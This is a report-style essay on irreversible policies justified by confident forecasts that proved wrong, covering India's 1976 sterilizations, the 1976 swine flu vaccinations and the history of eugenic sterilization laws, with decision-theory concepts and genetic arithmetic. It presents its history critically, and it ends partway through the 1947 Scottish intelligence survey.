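# Irreversible policies justified by confident forecasts that later proved wrong

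## What makes a policy irreversible and a forecast wrong

An irreversible policy is one whose main effects are impossible to undo, or far harder to undo than the policy was to adopt. Governments have sterilized people, capped births, jailed children for life and gone to war because experts forecast disaster. Several of those forecasts later proved wrong. The subject belongs partly to the history of public policy and partly to decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. It now also applies to proposals for drastic measures against the risks of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work.

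In November 1976, police surrounded Uttawar, a village south of Delhi, and all men and boys over 15 were called by loudspeaker to the school ground. Muhammad Yakoob, a father of four, was among those then sterilized. The Tribune's *Forced sterilisation haunts Palwal village decades after Emergency* quotes a rhyme he remembers from the posters, which promised that a few children would eat well and warned that many would cry from hunger. MEL Magazine, which spells his name Yaqoob, gives his age as 34. *Male Sterilization and Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2024) reports that the state sterilized 6.2 million men between April 1976 and February 1977. Population experts had forecast a mass famine, but it did not happen.

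That same autumn the United States vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks against a swine influenza that health officials thought might become a pandemic. The virus did not spread, but doctors found what looked like too many cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, among the vaccinated. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), written by two of the officials who ran it, reports that the suspension effectively ended the programme, but still defends the decision to vaccinate. The government could stop the injections with a press release, whereas no announcement by an Indian government could have returned Yakoob to where he was before the raid.

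### Degrees and kinds of irreversibility

Any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs one way, as the legal scholar Sunstein pointed out in *Irreversibility* (2010). People usually use the word more narrowly. Some mean the loss of option value, which is the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Others mean the loss of something unique that no payment can make up for.

The economist Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, treats reversibility as a scale running from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with absolute irreversibility as its end point. Three variables determine where a measure falls on the scale: how long its effects last, what it costs to revoke them, and whether anything can replace what was lost. Whether a replacement exists depends on what people valued. A new bridge fully replaces a demolished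 one for the drivers who cross it, but not at all for someone who loved the old ironwork.

Reversal cost combines these considerations. It is the money and time needed to return to the position before the policy, plus any harm left unrepaired. Unrepaired harm is included because some repairs succeed only in part. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable even where something can be done about it, if the remedy is not enough. Vasectomy is an example. Surgeons can sometimes rejoin the severed ducts, so the operation is not strictly final. But a vasectomy takes minutes, while the repair is long, delicate and uncertain, and a poor villager in 1976 had little prospect of getting it. Even a successful repair would not have given him back the years in between. The same policy can therefore have a moderate reversal cost for a rich patient in a city and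 a prohibitive one for a farmer.

A policy with a high reversal cost can still be a good one. Smallpox eradication was meant to be final, and nobody wants the disease back. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) reviews how environmental researchers use the term "irreversibility" and finds that it often carries value judgements as well as description. It is safer to keep the two separate. Reversal cost measures how much a government stands to lose if its reasons for a policy turn out to be bad, not whether those reasons were bad.

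A policy is irreversible for the person subjected to it when it ends their life or permanently alters their body, as execution and sterilization do. Shaguf Malik, a retired schoolteacher from Uttawar, told The Tribune that he was sterilized at 18, while his wife was pregnant with their first child.

A policy is irreversible for a society when it changes the make-up of a population or an economy in a way that remedies for individuals cannot undo. A country that has few births for a generation will later have few workers for each pensioner, and a subsequent rise in the birth rate cannot replace the missing adults. An industry that has lost its breeding stock, skilled workers and customers may not recover when the ban that destroyed it lapses. On a smaller scale, families in the village of Uttawar struggled for years to marry off their daughters because outsiders believed that all the village's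 men were sterile.

A policy is irreversible for the institution when it consists of a law nobody repeals or an agency nobody closes. The obstacle is political, since a legislature could in principle end the policy quickly. Such endings are rare. DeLeon (1977), in *A theory of termination in the policy process*, had few cases to study and argued that governments avoid closing programmes because doing so is "emotionally so unpalatable and politically so difficult". One defence is a stop point, which is a date or finding, fixed in advance, at which a programme halts unless the responsible body approves it again. A stop point set by date is called a sunset clause.

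A programme can be irreversible in one of these ways but not another. The American vaccinations of 1976 left no institution to dismantle, but some patients suffered lasting nerve damage.

### How a forecast fails

Modellers distinguish a forecast in the strict sense, which states what will happen, from a scenario projection, which states what would happen under certain conditions. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, add that a projection usually gives no probability for those conditions. The warnings used to justify drastic policies are nearly always projections, even when the speaker leaves out the "if". These conditional forecasts predict what will happen if nothing is done, so acting on them may prevent them from being tested. If the disaster then doesn't happen, there are at least three possible explanations, which reflect very differently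 on the forecaster.

Imagine an engineer who warns that an old dam above a town will burst within five years if the town leaves it alone.

- The council clears every house below the dam and does not touch the dam itself. Five years and two very wet winters later the wall is still standing. This is a refuted forecast: the stated outcome failed to occur by its date, for reasons other than the policy it justified.
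- The council drains the reservoir and rebuilds the wall, and the builders find a crack running almost the whole way through. The dam holds because the engineer spoke up. This is a self-defeating forecast, a warning that fails because people acted on it.
- The council demolishes the dam within a month and carts away the rubble before anyone has examined it. The forecast remains untested. The engineer may have saved the town or cost it a perfectly good dam, and nobody will find out which.

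*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a stylized epidemic in which the forecast determines the policy. The forecaster announces a probability F that infections will be high. The government orders social distancing whenever F is above one half, and distancing always works. If the forecaster announces 0.9, distancing follows and infections stay low, so the right figure was 0. If the forecaster announces 0.2, the government does nothing and infections soar, so the right figure was 1. Any single number the forecaster gives will be wrong, because no value of F matches the outcome it brings about.

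Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving two probabilities, one for each course of action. In this example, the probability of high infections is 1 without distancing and 0 with it, and announcing both figures does not make either false. This works fully only if the warning affects the outcome solely through the government's action. In practice, the public can react too. *Performative paternalism*, a 2025 philosophy paper, notes that people may respond to worsening conditions by complying with distancing rules more than the modellers expected. A warning can also frighten people into changing their habits before any compulsory measure takes effect. If that change prevents the disaster, the warning was self-defeating, but the compulsory measures were not what prevented it.

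A second problem remains even in the tidy case, because only one of the possible actions is ever taken. Boeken and colleagues therefore separate the accuracy of the forecast for the action taken from the accuracy of forecasts for the alternatives. In their example, the government picks the action with the lower forecast, orders distancing and sees few infections, which confirms the forecast for distancing. The higher forecast, for not distancing, is never tested. It could have been 0.1 instead of 1, and the government would have made the same choice and seen the same result, so as long as governments act, the record won't show whether a forecaster exaggerated the danger of inaction.

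This became an active dispute during Covid-19. According to *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* (2020), Britain and the United States took significant national action only after Imperial College London had projected millions of deaths without distancing, and the epidemic then departed from the worst case, as one would expect when people heed a projection. *What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, a 2025 paper by critics of the restrictions, objects that nobody could afterwards tell how realistic the warnings had been. Both accounts are logically sound. The critics also fairly complain that modellers typically did not project what would happen with the measures in place, the only scenario that could be checked against events. But they go too far in concluding that the warnings could never be tested. Places that acted late or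 not at all provide some evidence of what would have happened without the measures. Timing does too, because if the epidemic curve turns before a measure takes effect, the measure did little to cause the turn.

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub combined several teams' projections of cases, hospital admissions and deaths under four sets of assumptions. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) scored the projections only for weeks in which the assumptions had stayed close to reality, which left 31% of the projections. Unforeseen variants of the virus had made the assumptions wrong in half of the 14 published rounds, on average 22 weeks in.

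They could measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often forecasts come true, on what remained. A well-calibrated 95% range contains the actual figure 95 times in 100. For weekly cases, the pooled ranges contained it 79% of the time, and the typical single model's ranges only about 40%. These teams had fresh data every week and were forecasting only months ahead. People who forecast population or crime over several decades have far fewer chances to discover that they are overconfident.

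### The four claims

A forecast alone never justifies a drastic measure. Anyone who proposes one is claiming that a trend will continue, that it will cause great harm, that the measure will prevent the harm, and that nothing milder will. In the case of the dam, the claims are that the wall will keep cracking, that the flood will kill many people, that demolition will save them, and that patching the wall, lowering the water or installing a siren would not.

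Expertise on one claim does not carry over to the next. The engineer who measured the crack can judge the trend, but estimating the number of deaths requires knowing where people sleep and how quickly they can get uphill. The claim that no milder policy will work is the hardest to establish, because it covers every alternative, including those nobody has thought of, and it is also the easiest to leave unstated. A council that is 90% sure of each claim, given the ones before it, should be only about 66% sure of all four. At 80% each, the figure drops to 41%.

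The lesson depends on which claim fails. If the wall would have stopped cracking on its own, the demolition was needless. If demolition floods the town anyway, people suffer the flood as well as the loss of the dam. If a few loads of concrete would have held the wall, the engineer was right about the danger, but the council was still wrong to demolish the dam.

Waiting for better information is one of the milder alternatives, but it can cause a delay loss, which is the share of the forecast harm that can no longer be prevented because of the wait. If a proper survey of the wall takes a year, and a quarter of the expected deaths would occur in that year and could not be averted any other way, the delay loss is a quarter. If the engineer expects no trouble for ten years, the delay loss is close to zero. Sunstein describes a precautionary principle under which governments should pay a premium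 to freeze the status quo while they wait for information. This works only if the status quo can be frozen, and a cracking dam may keep getting worse.

### How the cases were chosen

This report examines seven cases to determine which of the four claims failed in each. They are the sterilization laws inspired by eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's inherited traits by controlling who has children; India's sterilization campaign; China's one-child policy; life sentences for American children during a scare over juvenile "superpredators"; the swine flu vaccinations of 1976; Denmark's cull of its farmed mink in 2020; and the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

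All seven cases meet the same conditions: experts stated the forecast with confidence, a state took drastic action because of it, and the outcome is either known or seriously disputed. The experts did not have to hold office. Gulati (2026), in *Emergency! Emergency!*, traces some of the groundwork for the Indian campaign to demographers at Princeton University. The measure also did not have to be irreversible in every respect, and the vaccinations are included partly because officials were able to stop them.

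The conditions exclude the many warnings that governments ignored, whether or not they came true. Seven cases chosen this way can show how a confident forecast leads to an irreversible policy, but they cannot be used to estimate how often confident forecasts fail.

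## Eugenic sterilization laws and the forecast behind them

The oldest of the seven cases grew out of statistics. Francis Galton, an English scientist and a cousin of Charles Darwin, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. He studied heredity by counting and measuring, whereas doctors had long noticed that some illnesses run in families but relied on anecdotes. *Model Heredity* (Haney, 2024) describes him as a mentor to Charles Davenport, the biologist who did most to build the movement in the United States. Galton mainly hoped that gifted people would have more children, while the Americans worried more about everyone else having children.

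Davenport founded the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, in 1910 with money from a railway magnate's widow, and put Harry Laughlin in charge of it. Its field workers interviewed families and drew up pedigrees showing who was insane, criminal or "feebleminded". The last term was used loosely for people with severe intellectual disabilities, people who did badly on the new intelligence tests and, often, unmarried mothers. Marks, in *The Eugenics Page*, quotes a 1911 book in which Davenport counted petty theft, promiscuity and the desertion of relatives among the traits of the feebleminded.

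### The forecast

Bleecker Van Wagenen set out the forecast in 1912 as chairman of a committee of the American Breeders' Association, a group of plant and animal breeders whose president was the US Secretary of Agriculture. He wrote in *Preliminary Report of the Committee of the Eugenic Section* that the number of people in the "defective classes" had "rapidly increased both absolutely and in proportion to the entire population". These classes included the feebleminded, the insane, epileptics, criminals, paupers, the blind, the deaf and the "constitutionally weak". He also wrote that normal families were becoming contaminated and that the cost to charity and the state was rising every year.

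Van Wagenen put the number of people in institutions in 1900 at 634,877, or 0.8% of the population. He thought it conservative to add 3 million people outside institutions whom he considered equally defective, and another 7 million on the borderline, who could just about look after themselves but whose "inferior blood" made them unfit to be parents. The total was about one American in seven. Only the 634,877 had been counted, and Van Wagenen admitted that the available statistics were not good enough to number any of the classes accurately.

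The psychologist Henry Goddard illustrated the forecast with the history of one family. In *The Kallikak Family*, Goddard (1912) traced the ancestry of a pupil at a training school in Vineland, New Jersey, whom he called Deborah Kallikak. He traced her back to a Revolutionary War soldier who fathered a son by a feebleminded tavern girl and later married a respectable woman. Goddard counted 480 descendants of the tavern girl and judged 143 of them feebleminded, but he found nearly all of the wife's descendants sound. He warned that such families were "multiplying at twice the rate of the general population" (quoted in *Darwin Day in America*, 2019). In February 1912, months before the book came out, the *New-York Daily Tribune* put the girl's relations at more than 750 and headed its account of them "A most lamentable crop" (article preserved by the Disability History Museum).

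Nobody had measured whether these families were growing faster than others. The best evidence for a trend was the rising share of Americans in institutions, which Laughlin put at 0.59% in 1890, 0.807% in 1900 and 0.914% in 1910 on a lantern slide (*Working out of the segregation and sterilization program*, Eugenics Archive, c. 1915). But a state that builds an asylum will fill it with people who used to live at home. In 1890 census takers counted 95,609 feebleminded people outside institutions and only 5,254 inside. With so many still outside, the number of inmates could climb for decades without any increase in the number of feebleminded people.

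### The promised remedy

Davenport wrote in 1912 that if society segregated mental defectives and antisocial people throughout their reproductive years, "the crop of defectives will be reduced to practically nothing" after one generation. The historian Paul (2001) cites this in *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses* as typical of the movement's early confidence. Madison Grant, a New York lawyer whose best-selling 1916 book is quoted by Marks, expected sterilization to solve the problem in a hundred years. Laughlin (1914), in *Calculations on the Working Out of a Proposed Program of Sterilization*, estimated that it would take about 65 years and fifteen million operations. Grant's timetable was more than three times as long as Davenport's, though both men relied on much the same research.

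Under Laughlin's plan, the state would commit people to institutions, hold them for a few years, sterilize them and release them, freeing their beds for others. He aimed in this way to eliminate the tenth of the population he considered lowest, and he published six conditions under which his table of projected results would hold.

| Laughlin's condition | What it rested on |
|---|---|
| The stock to be eliminated, including people who showed no defect themselves, is 10% of the population | A cut-off he chose; institutions held less than 1% |
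| Where allowed to reproduce, it grows as fast as the general population plus 5% every five years | A guess |
| Institutions take in people at a rate that also outpaces the population by 5% every five years | Three census counts, plus the hope that legislatures would keep paying |
| Inmates match the whole stock in age and sex | A simplification |
| The average stay is five years | A planning figure |
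| The federal government keeps out potential parents from abroad whose innate traits fall in the range of the lowest tenth | A political hope; nobody had a test for innate traits |

The forecast is the growth rate in the second row, and it implies a much slower disaster than the speeches described. A group that gains 5% on everyone else every five years would grow from a tenth of the population to between 17% and 19% in 65 years, and would take more than two centuries to reach half. If states had spent ten years finding out whether the trend existed, the group's share would have risen from 10% to about 11%, so the loss from delay was small on Laughlin's own figures.

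Laughlin wanted to eliminate carriers as well as people with visible defects, but institutions could admit only people whose defects someone had noticed. Geneticists soon worked out how much this limit slowed the programme.

### From Indiana to Virginia

Sterilization began before any law permitted it. Harry Sharp, the surgeon at a reformatory in Jeffersonville, Indiana, performed vasectomies on 176 inmates from 1899 onwards. Van Wagenen recorded that all of them had asked for the operation, though it is hard to know whether a prisoner's request to a prison doctor is voluntary. Indiana passed the first eugenic sterilization law in 1907, and Sharp then operated on about 125 men under compulsion. The compulsory operations stopped when a new governor took office in January 1909.

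By 1912 eight states had eugenic sterilization laws, but only Indiana and California had made much use of them. California's hospitals had sterilized 220 people in under two years, 34 of them aged 19 or younger. Van Wagenen acknowledged that the public had not demanded the laws. He attributed them to small groups of enthusiasts with influence in the legislatures, and in at least two states chiefly to a single physician.

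His committee was also less sure of the remedy than of the danger. It listed ten possible measures, including segregation, education, better living conditions, euthanasia and doing nothing, and did not show that the milder ones would fail. It concluded that so little was known that "only a few types could safely be selected" for compulsory sterilization, and it thought vasectomy more promising when doctors persuaded patients to consent. It also objected that vasectomy might not be permanent, noting that "Castration only is sure".

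Laughlin was the secretary of that committee. Ten years later he declared that the experimental period for such legislation had passed and published a model statute. Wellerstein's *Harry Laughlin's "Model Eugenical Sterilization Law"* reproduces the text. The statute covered ten "socially inadequate" classes, including epileptics, the deaf, the blind, orphans, tramps and paupers, whether or not they lived in institutions. Laughlin himself had epilepsy, as Wellerstein points out. A State Eugenicist would investigate families, with the power to make arrests. A court could then order sterilization if at least a quarter of a person's possible children would probably turn out inadequate, or if half would carry the trait without showing it. If either side asked for a jury, a majority of six jurors would decide.

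Virginia passed a narrower law in 1924, drafted by the lawyer Aubrey Strode. Cohen, in *Imbeciles*, doubts that Strode believed strongly in the cause. Strode persuaded the state hospital board to sterilize nobody until the courts had ruled on the statute, which delayed operations for three years and may have spared hundreds of people for that long. But the judges had to decide whether Virginia had the power to sterilize people, and nobody used the three years to find out whether the feebleminded were in fact multiplying.

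### Buck v. Bell

The superintendent of the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded picked 18-year-old Carrie Buck for the test case. Her mother was already an inmate, and Buck had recently had a baby girl, so the state could argue that the defect ran through three generations. Laughlin gave a written expert opinion on her heredity without ever meeting her. American Heritage notes that none of the justices who decided her case met her either.

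The US Supreme Court ruled against her on 2 May 1927. According to Teaching American History's *The Progressive Era*, the vote was eight to one, with Pierce Butler, a Catholic, dissenting. In an opinion of only a few pages, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that since the nation may call on its best citizens to die for it in war, it may ask a lesser sacrifice of those who already drain its strength, "in order to prevent our being swamped with incompetence". He stated this eugenic forecast as fact and gave no evidence for it. He added that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes", and ended: "Three generations of imbeciles are enough."

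The vaccination precedent was a 1905 case from Massachusetts, where smallpox had already broken out. The man who lost that case had to pay a five-dollar fine, whereas a surgeon removed part of Buck's Fallopian tubes on 19 October 1927.

Historians, above all the legal scholar Paul Lombardo, later went through the records and found that the state's case was wrong on nearly every point. Buck had spent five years at school and reached the sixth grade, and her last teacher had rated her conduct and lessons "very good". Her foster parents then took her out of school to do housework. She became pregnant, she said, because their nephew raped her, and they had her committed soon afterwards. Her own lawyer, who had once sat on the board of the Colony and was an old friend of Strode's, called no witnesses.

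The evidence about the third generation came from a social worker, who thought the baby, then about seven months old, had a look that was "not quite normal". The child, Vivian, later earned good marks and made her school's honour roll in 1931. She died of an intestinal illness the next year, aged eight. Nobody had shown that Carrie Buck had a defect to pass on, so sterilizing her would have done nothing to help even if the forecast had been sound.

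The ruling removed the legal doubt that had kept many states from using their laws. Cohen counts 322 sterilizations of institutionalized people nationwide in 1925 and 2,362 in 1928 and 1929 combined. Slightly more than half of those sterilized up to 1927 were men, but over the next five years two-thirds were women. By 1931, 28 of the 48 states had a sterilization law.

Some states set up boards to review each case. North Carolina's Eugenics Board considered 236 new cases between October 1933 and June 1935 and ordered 231 operations, according to records published by NCpedia.

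### How many people

Other countries soon passed sterilization laws: Denmark in 1929, Germany in 1933, Sweden and Norway in 1934, Finland in 1935, Estonia in 1936 and Iceland in 1938. Japan passed a first law in 1940, which led to a few hundred operations, and a much broader one in 1948.

| Country | Period | People sterilized | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1907 to the 1970s | 60,000 to 64,000 | Operations done outside the state laws |
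| Germany | 1934 to 1945 | About 375,000 to 400,000, or more | Victims who never came before a court |
| Sweden | 1935 to 1975 | About 63,000 | How many truly consented |
| Japan | 1948 to 1996 | About 25,000 | How many of some 8,500 recorded consents were free |

*When California sterilized 20,000 citizens* (Lake Tahoe News, 2016) gives the lower American figure, with a third of the operations in California, and Wellerstein gives the higher one. Both probably undercount the sterilizations doctors performed for eugenic reasons. By 1912, Van Wagenen had found that institutions performed more sterilizations without legal authority than under the statutes, usually with the consent of a parent or guardian and for a mix of medical and eugenic reasons.

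Cohen reports that Germany's hereditary health courts, which decided cases under the 1933 law, issued 375,000 sterilization orders. He notes that some estimates of the number of people sterilized are far higher. An independent estimate from Kaelber, a sociologist who has compiled histories of the American state programmes, supports the scale of Cohen's figure. Kaelber puts the German rate from 1934 to 1939 at 75 to 80 sterilizations a year per 100,000 residents, which in a country of about 67 million people makes 300,000 to 320,000 operations in six years. The higher estimates include the war years, the annexed territories, and victims such as Roma and the children of German women and black French soldiers, some of whom the regime sterilized without a hearing.

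The Swedish total is fairly reliable because a government board kept files. The dispute is over how many of the operations were voluntary. Most of the patients were women, and most had signed an application. In later decades, many applicants were exhausted mothers who may well have wanted the operation. But officials could make sterilization a condition of leaving an institution, getting married or having an abortion. Sweden had about 6.4 million people in 1940, so even if just a third of the operations were coerced, that third alone amounted to more than six times the American rate per head.

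In Japan, a 2023 parliamentary report found that doctors had carried out about 16,500 of the 25,000 sterilizations without consent. The two youngest patients were nine years old.

Laughlin had called for fifteen million sterilizations, or about 230,000 a year. American states carried out less than half of one per cent of that total over some seven decades, far too few to have prevented the increase in "defectives" that he and Davenport forecast.

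### Repeals, apologies and payments

American legislatures began repealing their sterilization laws in the 1970s. Virginia repealed its law in 1974 and California in 1979. North Carolina's programme lasted until 1977, according to Teaching American History. Sweden replaced its law in the mid-1970s, and Japan kept the eugenic clauses of its 1948 law until 1996. The US Supreme Court has never overruled Buck v. Bell, although in 1942 it struck down an Oklahoma law that allowed the sterilization of habitual criminals, because the law exempted embezzlers but not thieves.

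Repealing the sterilization laws protected people who had not yet been sterilized but did nothing for those who had. The governor of Virginia apologized in 2002, on the seventy-fifth anniversary of the Buck ruling, but Carrie Buck had died in 1983.

Compensation came later still, beginning in 2013 when North Carolina became the first American state to approve it, with a $10 million fund. Its programme had sterilized about 7,600 people. The state approved roughly 220 claims and paid about $45,000 on each. It rejected claims from the heirs of anyone who had died before mid-2013, and from people whose sterilizations county officials had approved without submitting the case to the Eugenics Board. Virginia followed in 2015 with $25,000 for each survivor. In 2021 California set up a fund that also covered women sterilized in its prisons long after the state repealed its sterilization law.

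After a 1997 newspaper series caused a scandal, Sweden paid 175,000 kronor each, then a little over $20,000, to about 1,600 people who had been sterilized. West Germany had offered a single payment of 5,000 marks in 1980, but for decades German governments refused to class sterilized people with other victims of Nazi persecution. The German parliament formally recognized them as victims of that persecution in January 2025, when hardly any were still alive.

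Japan's government argued for years that the sterilizations were legal at the time and that the 20-year limit on claims had run out. In 2019, after a woman from Miyagi sued, parliament apologized and offered each survivor 3.2 million yen. By mid-2024 about 1,100 people had qualified, roughly 4% of those sterilized, compared with about 3% in both North Carolina and Sweden. Many of the others had died. Some had no records to prove what had happened, some had never learned what the operation was, and some did not want their families to know.

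On 3 July 2024 Japan's Supreme Court held that the sterilization provisions had been unconstitutional from the day they were enacted. It also refused to let the state rely on the time limit, which it said would be gravely unjust. In October parliament approved payments of 15 million yen, about $100,000, for each person sterilized and 5 million for their spouses, and this time it allowed surviving relatives to claim on behalf of the dead. The scheme opened in January 2025 and accepts claims until January 2030. Doctors had sterilized one of the winning plaintiffs, who goes by the name Saburo Kita, when he was 14. He told his wife only shortly before she died, and he was 81 when the court ruled.

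## How the eugenic forecast failed and why the laws survived it

The eugenicists' promise of quick results was the first part of their case to fail. Davenport had expected to eliminate most mental defect within a generation. He and Goddard believed that feeblemindedness was a recessive trait, which appears only in people who inherit the same gene from both parents. People with a single copy are carriers, who don't show the trait but can pass the gene on. If Davenport and Goddard were right, the speed at which sterilization would act could be calculated with some algebra, and two geneticists published the implications in 1917.

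### The arithmetic of a hidden gene

The calculation starts from a rule that the mathematician G. H. Hardy and the physician Wilhelm Weinberg discovered independently in 1908. Suppose a share q of the copies of a gene in a population are harmful and the rest, p, are normal. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, p² of their children have two normal copies, 2pq are carriers and q² have two harmful copies. *Century of Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium* compares the rule to Newton's first law of motion, because the proportions stay the same until something disturbs them. For a trait that affects 1 person in 100, q² is 0.01 and q is 0.1. Carriers then make up 18% of the population and hold nine-tenths of the harmful copies.

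If no affected person ever has a child, the parents of the next generation are all carriers or have two normal copies. Half the genes that carriers pass on are harmful, so the new frequency is pq/(p² + 2pq), which simplifies to q/(1 + q). Repeating the step for n generations gives q/(1 + nq).

| Affected at the start | Carriers | Harmful copies held by carriers | Fall in cases after one generation | Generations until cases fall tenfold |
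|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 90% | 17% | 22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 97% | 6% | 68 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 99% | 2% | 216 |

The programme slows as the gene becomes rarer, because a larger share of the remaining copies is in carriers whom nobody can identify. At 30 years per generation, the first row represents more than six centuries.

Edward East, an American geneticist, first pointed out what this meant for eugenics, and Reginald Punnett, the professor of genetics at Cambridge, refined the argument the same year. Punnett later explained it to general readers, and *The Feeble-Minded* (1928), an article in New Zealand's Hauraki Plains Gazette, summarized his figures. New York State estimated that 3 people in 1,000 were feebleminded, which implied that more than a tenth of its population were carriers. The writer observed that this meant spending a great deal of money for the sake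 of very distant generations, and that scientists might well have overturned the laws of heredity by then.

Neither East nor Punnett opposed eugenics. Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues (2026) report in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* that Punnett told a eugenics congress in 1912 that feeblemindedness was a promising target for elimination through segregation. Many eugenicists in the 1920s saw the discovery of so many hidden carriers as a reason to look for them.

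The statistician R. A. Fisher, a eugenicist since his student days, used the same formula in 1924 to defend sterilization. He calculated that sterilizing every affected person would reduce cases by 17.4% in one generation and by more than 40% in three, figures that correspond to a trait affecting 1 person in 100. He also pointed out that eugenicists had never needed to eliminate every case. His mathematics was right, and a fall of a sixth in 30 years would be respectable for many public health programmes. The formula showed that Davenport's timetable was wrong, but not that a slower programme was pointless.

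Fisher's figure does depend on two generous assumptions. The first is that feeblemindedness is more common than New York's rate of 3 in 1,000, at which the first-generation fall would be 10% instead of 17.4%. The second is that the state reaches everyone affected before they have children. In 1890, American census takers found only about one feebleminded person in twenty in an institution, and sterilizing only that one in twenty would reduce Fisher's 17.4% to about 0.9%.

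Britain's Eugenics Society printed thousands of copies of the article for its campaign to legalize voluntary sterilization. Parliament rejected the society's bill in July 1931 by 167 votes to 89.

### Many genes, shared homes and bad diagnoses

All these calculations depended on the assumption that a single recessive gene caused feeblemindedness. Barker (1989), in *The Biology of Stupidity*, quotes Fisher's caution that "no responsible authority" would claim that all cases were genetically alike. Others were less careful, and critics had been attacking their evidence since 1913.

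David Heron of the Galton Laboratory in London attacked the American studies because he wanted eugenics to succeed and feared that slipshod work would discredit it. According to *Eugenics and Modern Biology* (Allen, 2011), Heron found that when two apparently normal parents had a feebleminded child, the investigators assumed that both were carriers and then searched the family history for ancestors they could label feebleminded. They were therefore assuming the theory they were supposed to be testing. Cain's *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect* explains that Heron also objected to the American rule that "weakness should marry strength", because on the Americans' own theory such marriages would produce children who looked normal but carried the gene.

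Heron also noticed that some of the tables covered only families with at least one feebleminded child, which exaggerates how often the trait appears. Each child of two carriers has a one in four chance of being affected. But if we count only those two-child families with at least one affected child, 57% of the children are affected.

The diagnoses were no better. Thomas Hunt Morgan, the leading American geneticist of the time, wrote in 1925 that it was "extravagant" to claim a single gene for feeblemindedness before anyone could define where the condition began and ended. He added that families share living conditions as well as genes, so crime and drunkenness throughout a pedigree might be habits that relatives had learned from each other. Davenport's work repeatedly had this problem. In 1916 he published pedigrees for the inheritance of pellagra, a disease caused by too little niacin in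 the diet, and in 1919 he traced a love of the sea in naval officers' families to a recessive gene.

In 1934 a British government committee, whose only geneticist was Fisher, called Goddard's work "unscientific" and said that Goddard's field workers had found what they were told to look for. The committee still recommended that Parliament legalize voluntary sterilization.

Single genes do cause some severe disabilities. Phenylketonuria, which a Norwegian doctor identified in 1934, is a recessive disorder that affects roughly 1 baby in 10,000 in many European populations. It therefore belongs in the bottom row of the table, where sterilization has almost no effect, and since the 1950s doctors have been able to prevent most of the damage with a special diet. But Fraser Roberts and Slater (1948), in *Genetics, Medicine, And Practical Eugenics*, wrote that single genes are very rarely responsible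 for the inherited differences among normal people. If many genes each contribute a little to ability, there is no natural cutoff for sterilization. The psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose (1939), in *Is Our National Intelligence Declining*, had already called sterilization "an inefficient instrument" because it is all-or-nothing, while ability varies by degrees.

### The forecast of falling intelligence

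By the 1930s some British researchers had replaced the forecast of a "menace of the feebleminded" with a broader one. They argued that across the whole range of ability, duller parents were having more children than brighter ones, so the nation's average intelligence would fall. Unlike the earlier forecast, this one included a number and a way to test it.

The psychologist Raymond Cattell gave his own intelligence tests to 3,700 ten-year-olds in Leicester and south Devon and recorded how many siblings each had. According to a review of his 1937 book *The Fight for Our National Intelligence*, the brighter children generally had fewer siblings, and the pattern was remarkably regular across the range. Cattell concluded that Britain's average IQ was falling by about one point every ten years.

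A summary of the argument in The Spectator (1937) predicted that school attainment would drop by about six months in a generation, that juvenile crime would probably go on rising, and that escapist films and best-sellers might displace serious novels and plays. The article also cited official figures for mental deficiency, which had risen from 4.61 per 1,000 people in 1906 to more than 8 in 1929, but treated them only as hints of a trend. That caution was sensible, because officials who search harder find more cases. The article's remedies were much milder than its forecast: birth-control clinics, better child allowances for middle-class parents, and scholarships for able children whatever their parents earned.

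In *Intelligence and Fertility* (1940), the physician and geneticist Fraser Roberts lowered Cattell's estimate that average IQ was falling by three points per generation. Cattell's test spread children over a wider range of scores than the standard Binet test, so his three points were equivalent to between one and a half and two on the usual scale. Fraser Roberts and his colleagues had studied schoolchildren in Bath and estimated a fall of a little over one and a half points. He said the effect would be "catastrophic" if it continued for long. He calculated that a drop in the average from 100 to 98.5 would mean 20% fewer people with an IQ of 130 or more, and over 20% more with an IQ of 70 or less.

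Nobody had observed this fall. Researchers could not easily test parents, because adult scores depend too much on occupation and experience, so they tested children and counted siblings. They used the resemblance between siblings to estimate the average score of the brothers and sisters of dull, average and bright children. They then weighted each group by its size to get the expected average for the next generation. The method left out everyone who had no children. It also treated the resemblance between siblings as inherited, although siblings grow up in the same home.

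Fraser Roberts acknowledged that the gap in family size probably dated only from the late nineteenth century and might soon close. He also stressed that it ran through the whole population, from the dullest to the brightest. Sterilization could hardly have stopped a decline in intelligence caused by such a gap. Even if half the differences in IQ are inherited, sterilizing the lowest-scoring 1% of people before they have children raises the next generation's average by only about a fifth of a point.

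### Two surveys of Scottish children

Scotland was the best place to test the forecast, because on 1 June 1932 its schools had given the same intelligence test to 87,498 children born in 1921, about 95% of those at school. According to *An intelligent Scotland* (Deary, 2013), Fraser Roberts himself suggested repeating the test, and the Eugenics Society paid part of the cost. Researchers on the project's committee urged Godfrey Thomson, the Edinburgh professor who had devised the test, to examine a whole year group again instead of a sample.

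On 4 June 1947, Scottish schools gave 70,805 children born in 1936 the same test that children had taken in 1932. Lothian Birth Cohorts' *The Scottish Mental Survey of 1947* reports that the average score rose from 34.5 out of 76 in 1932 to 36.7 in 1947.

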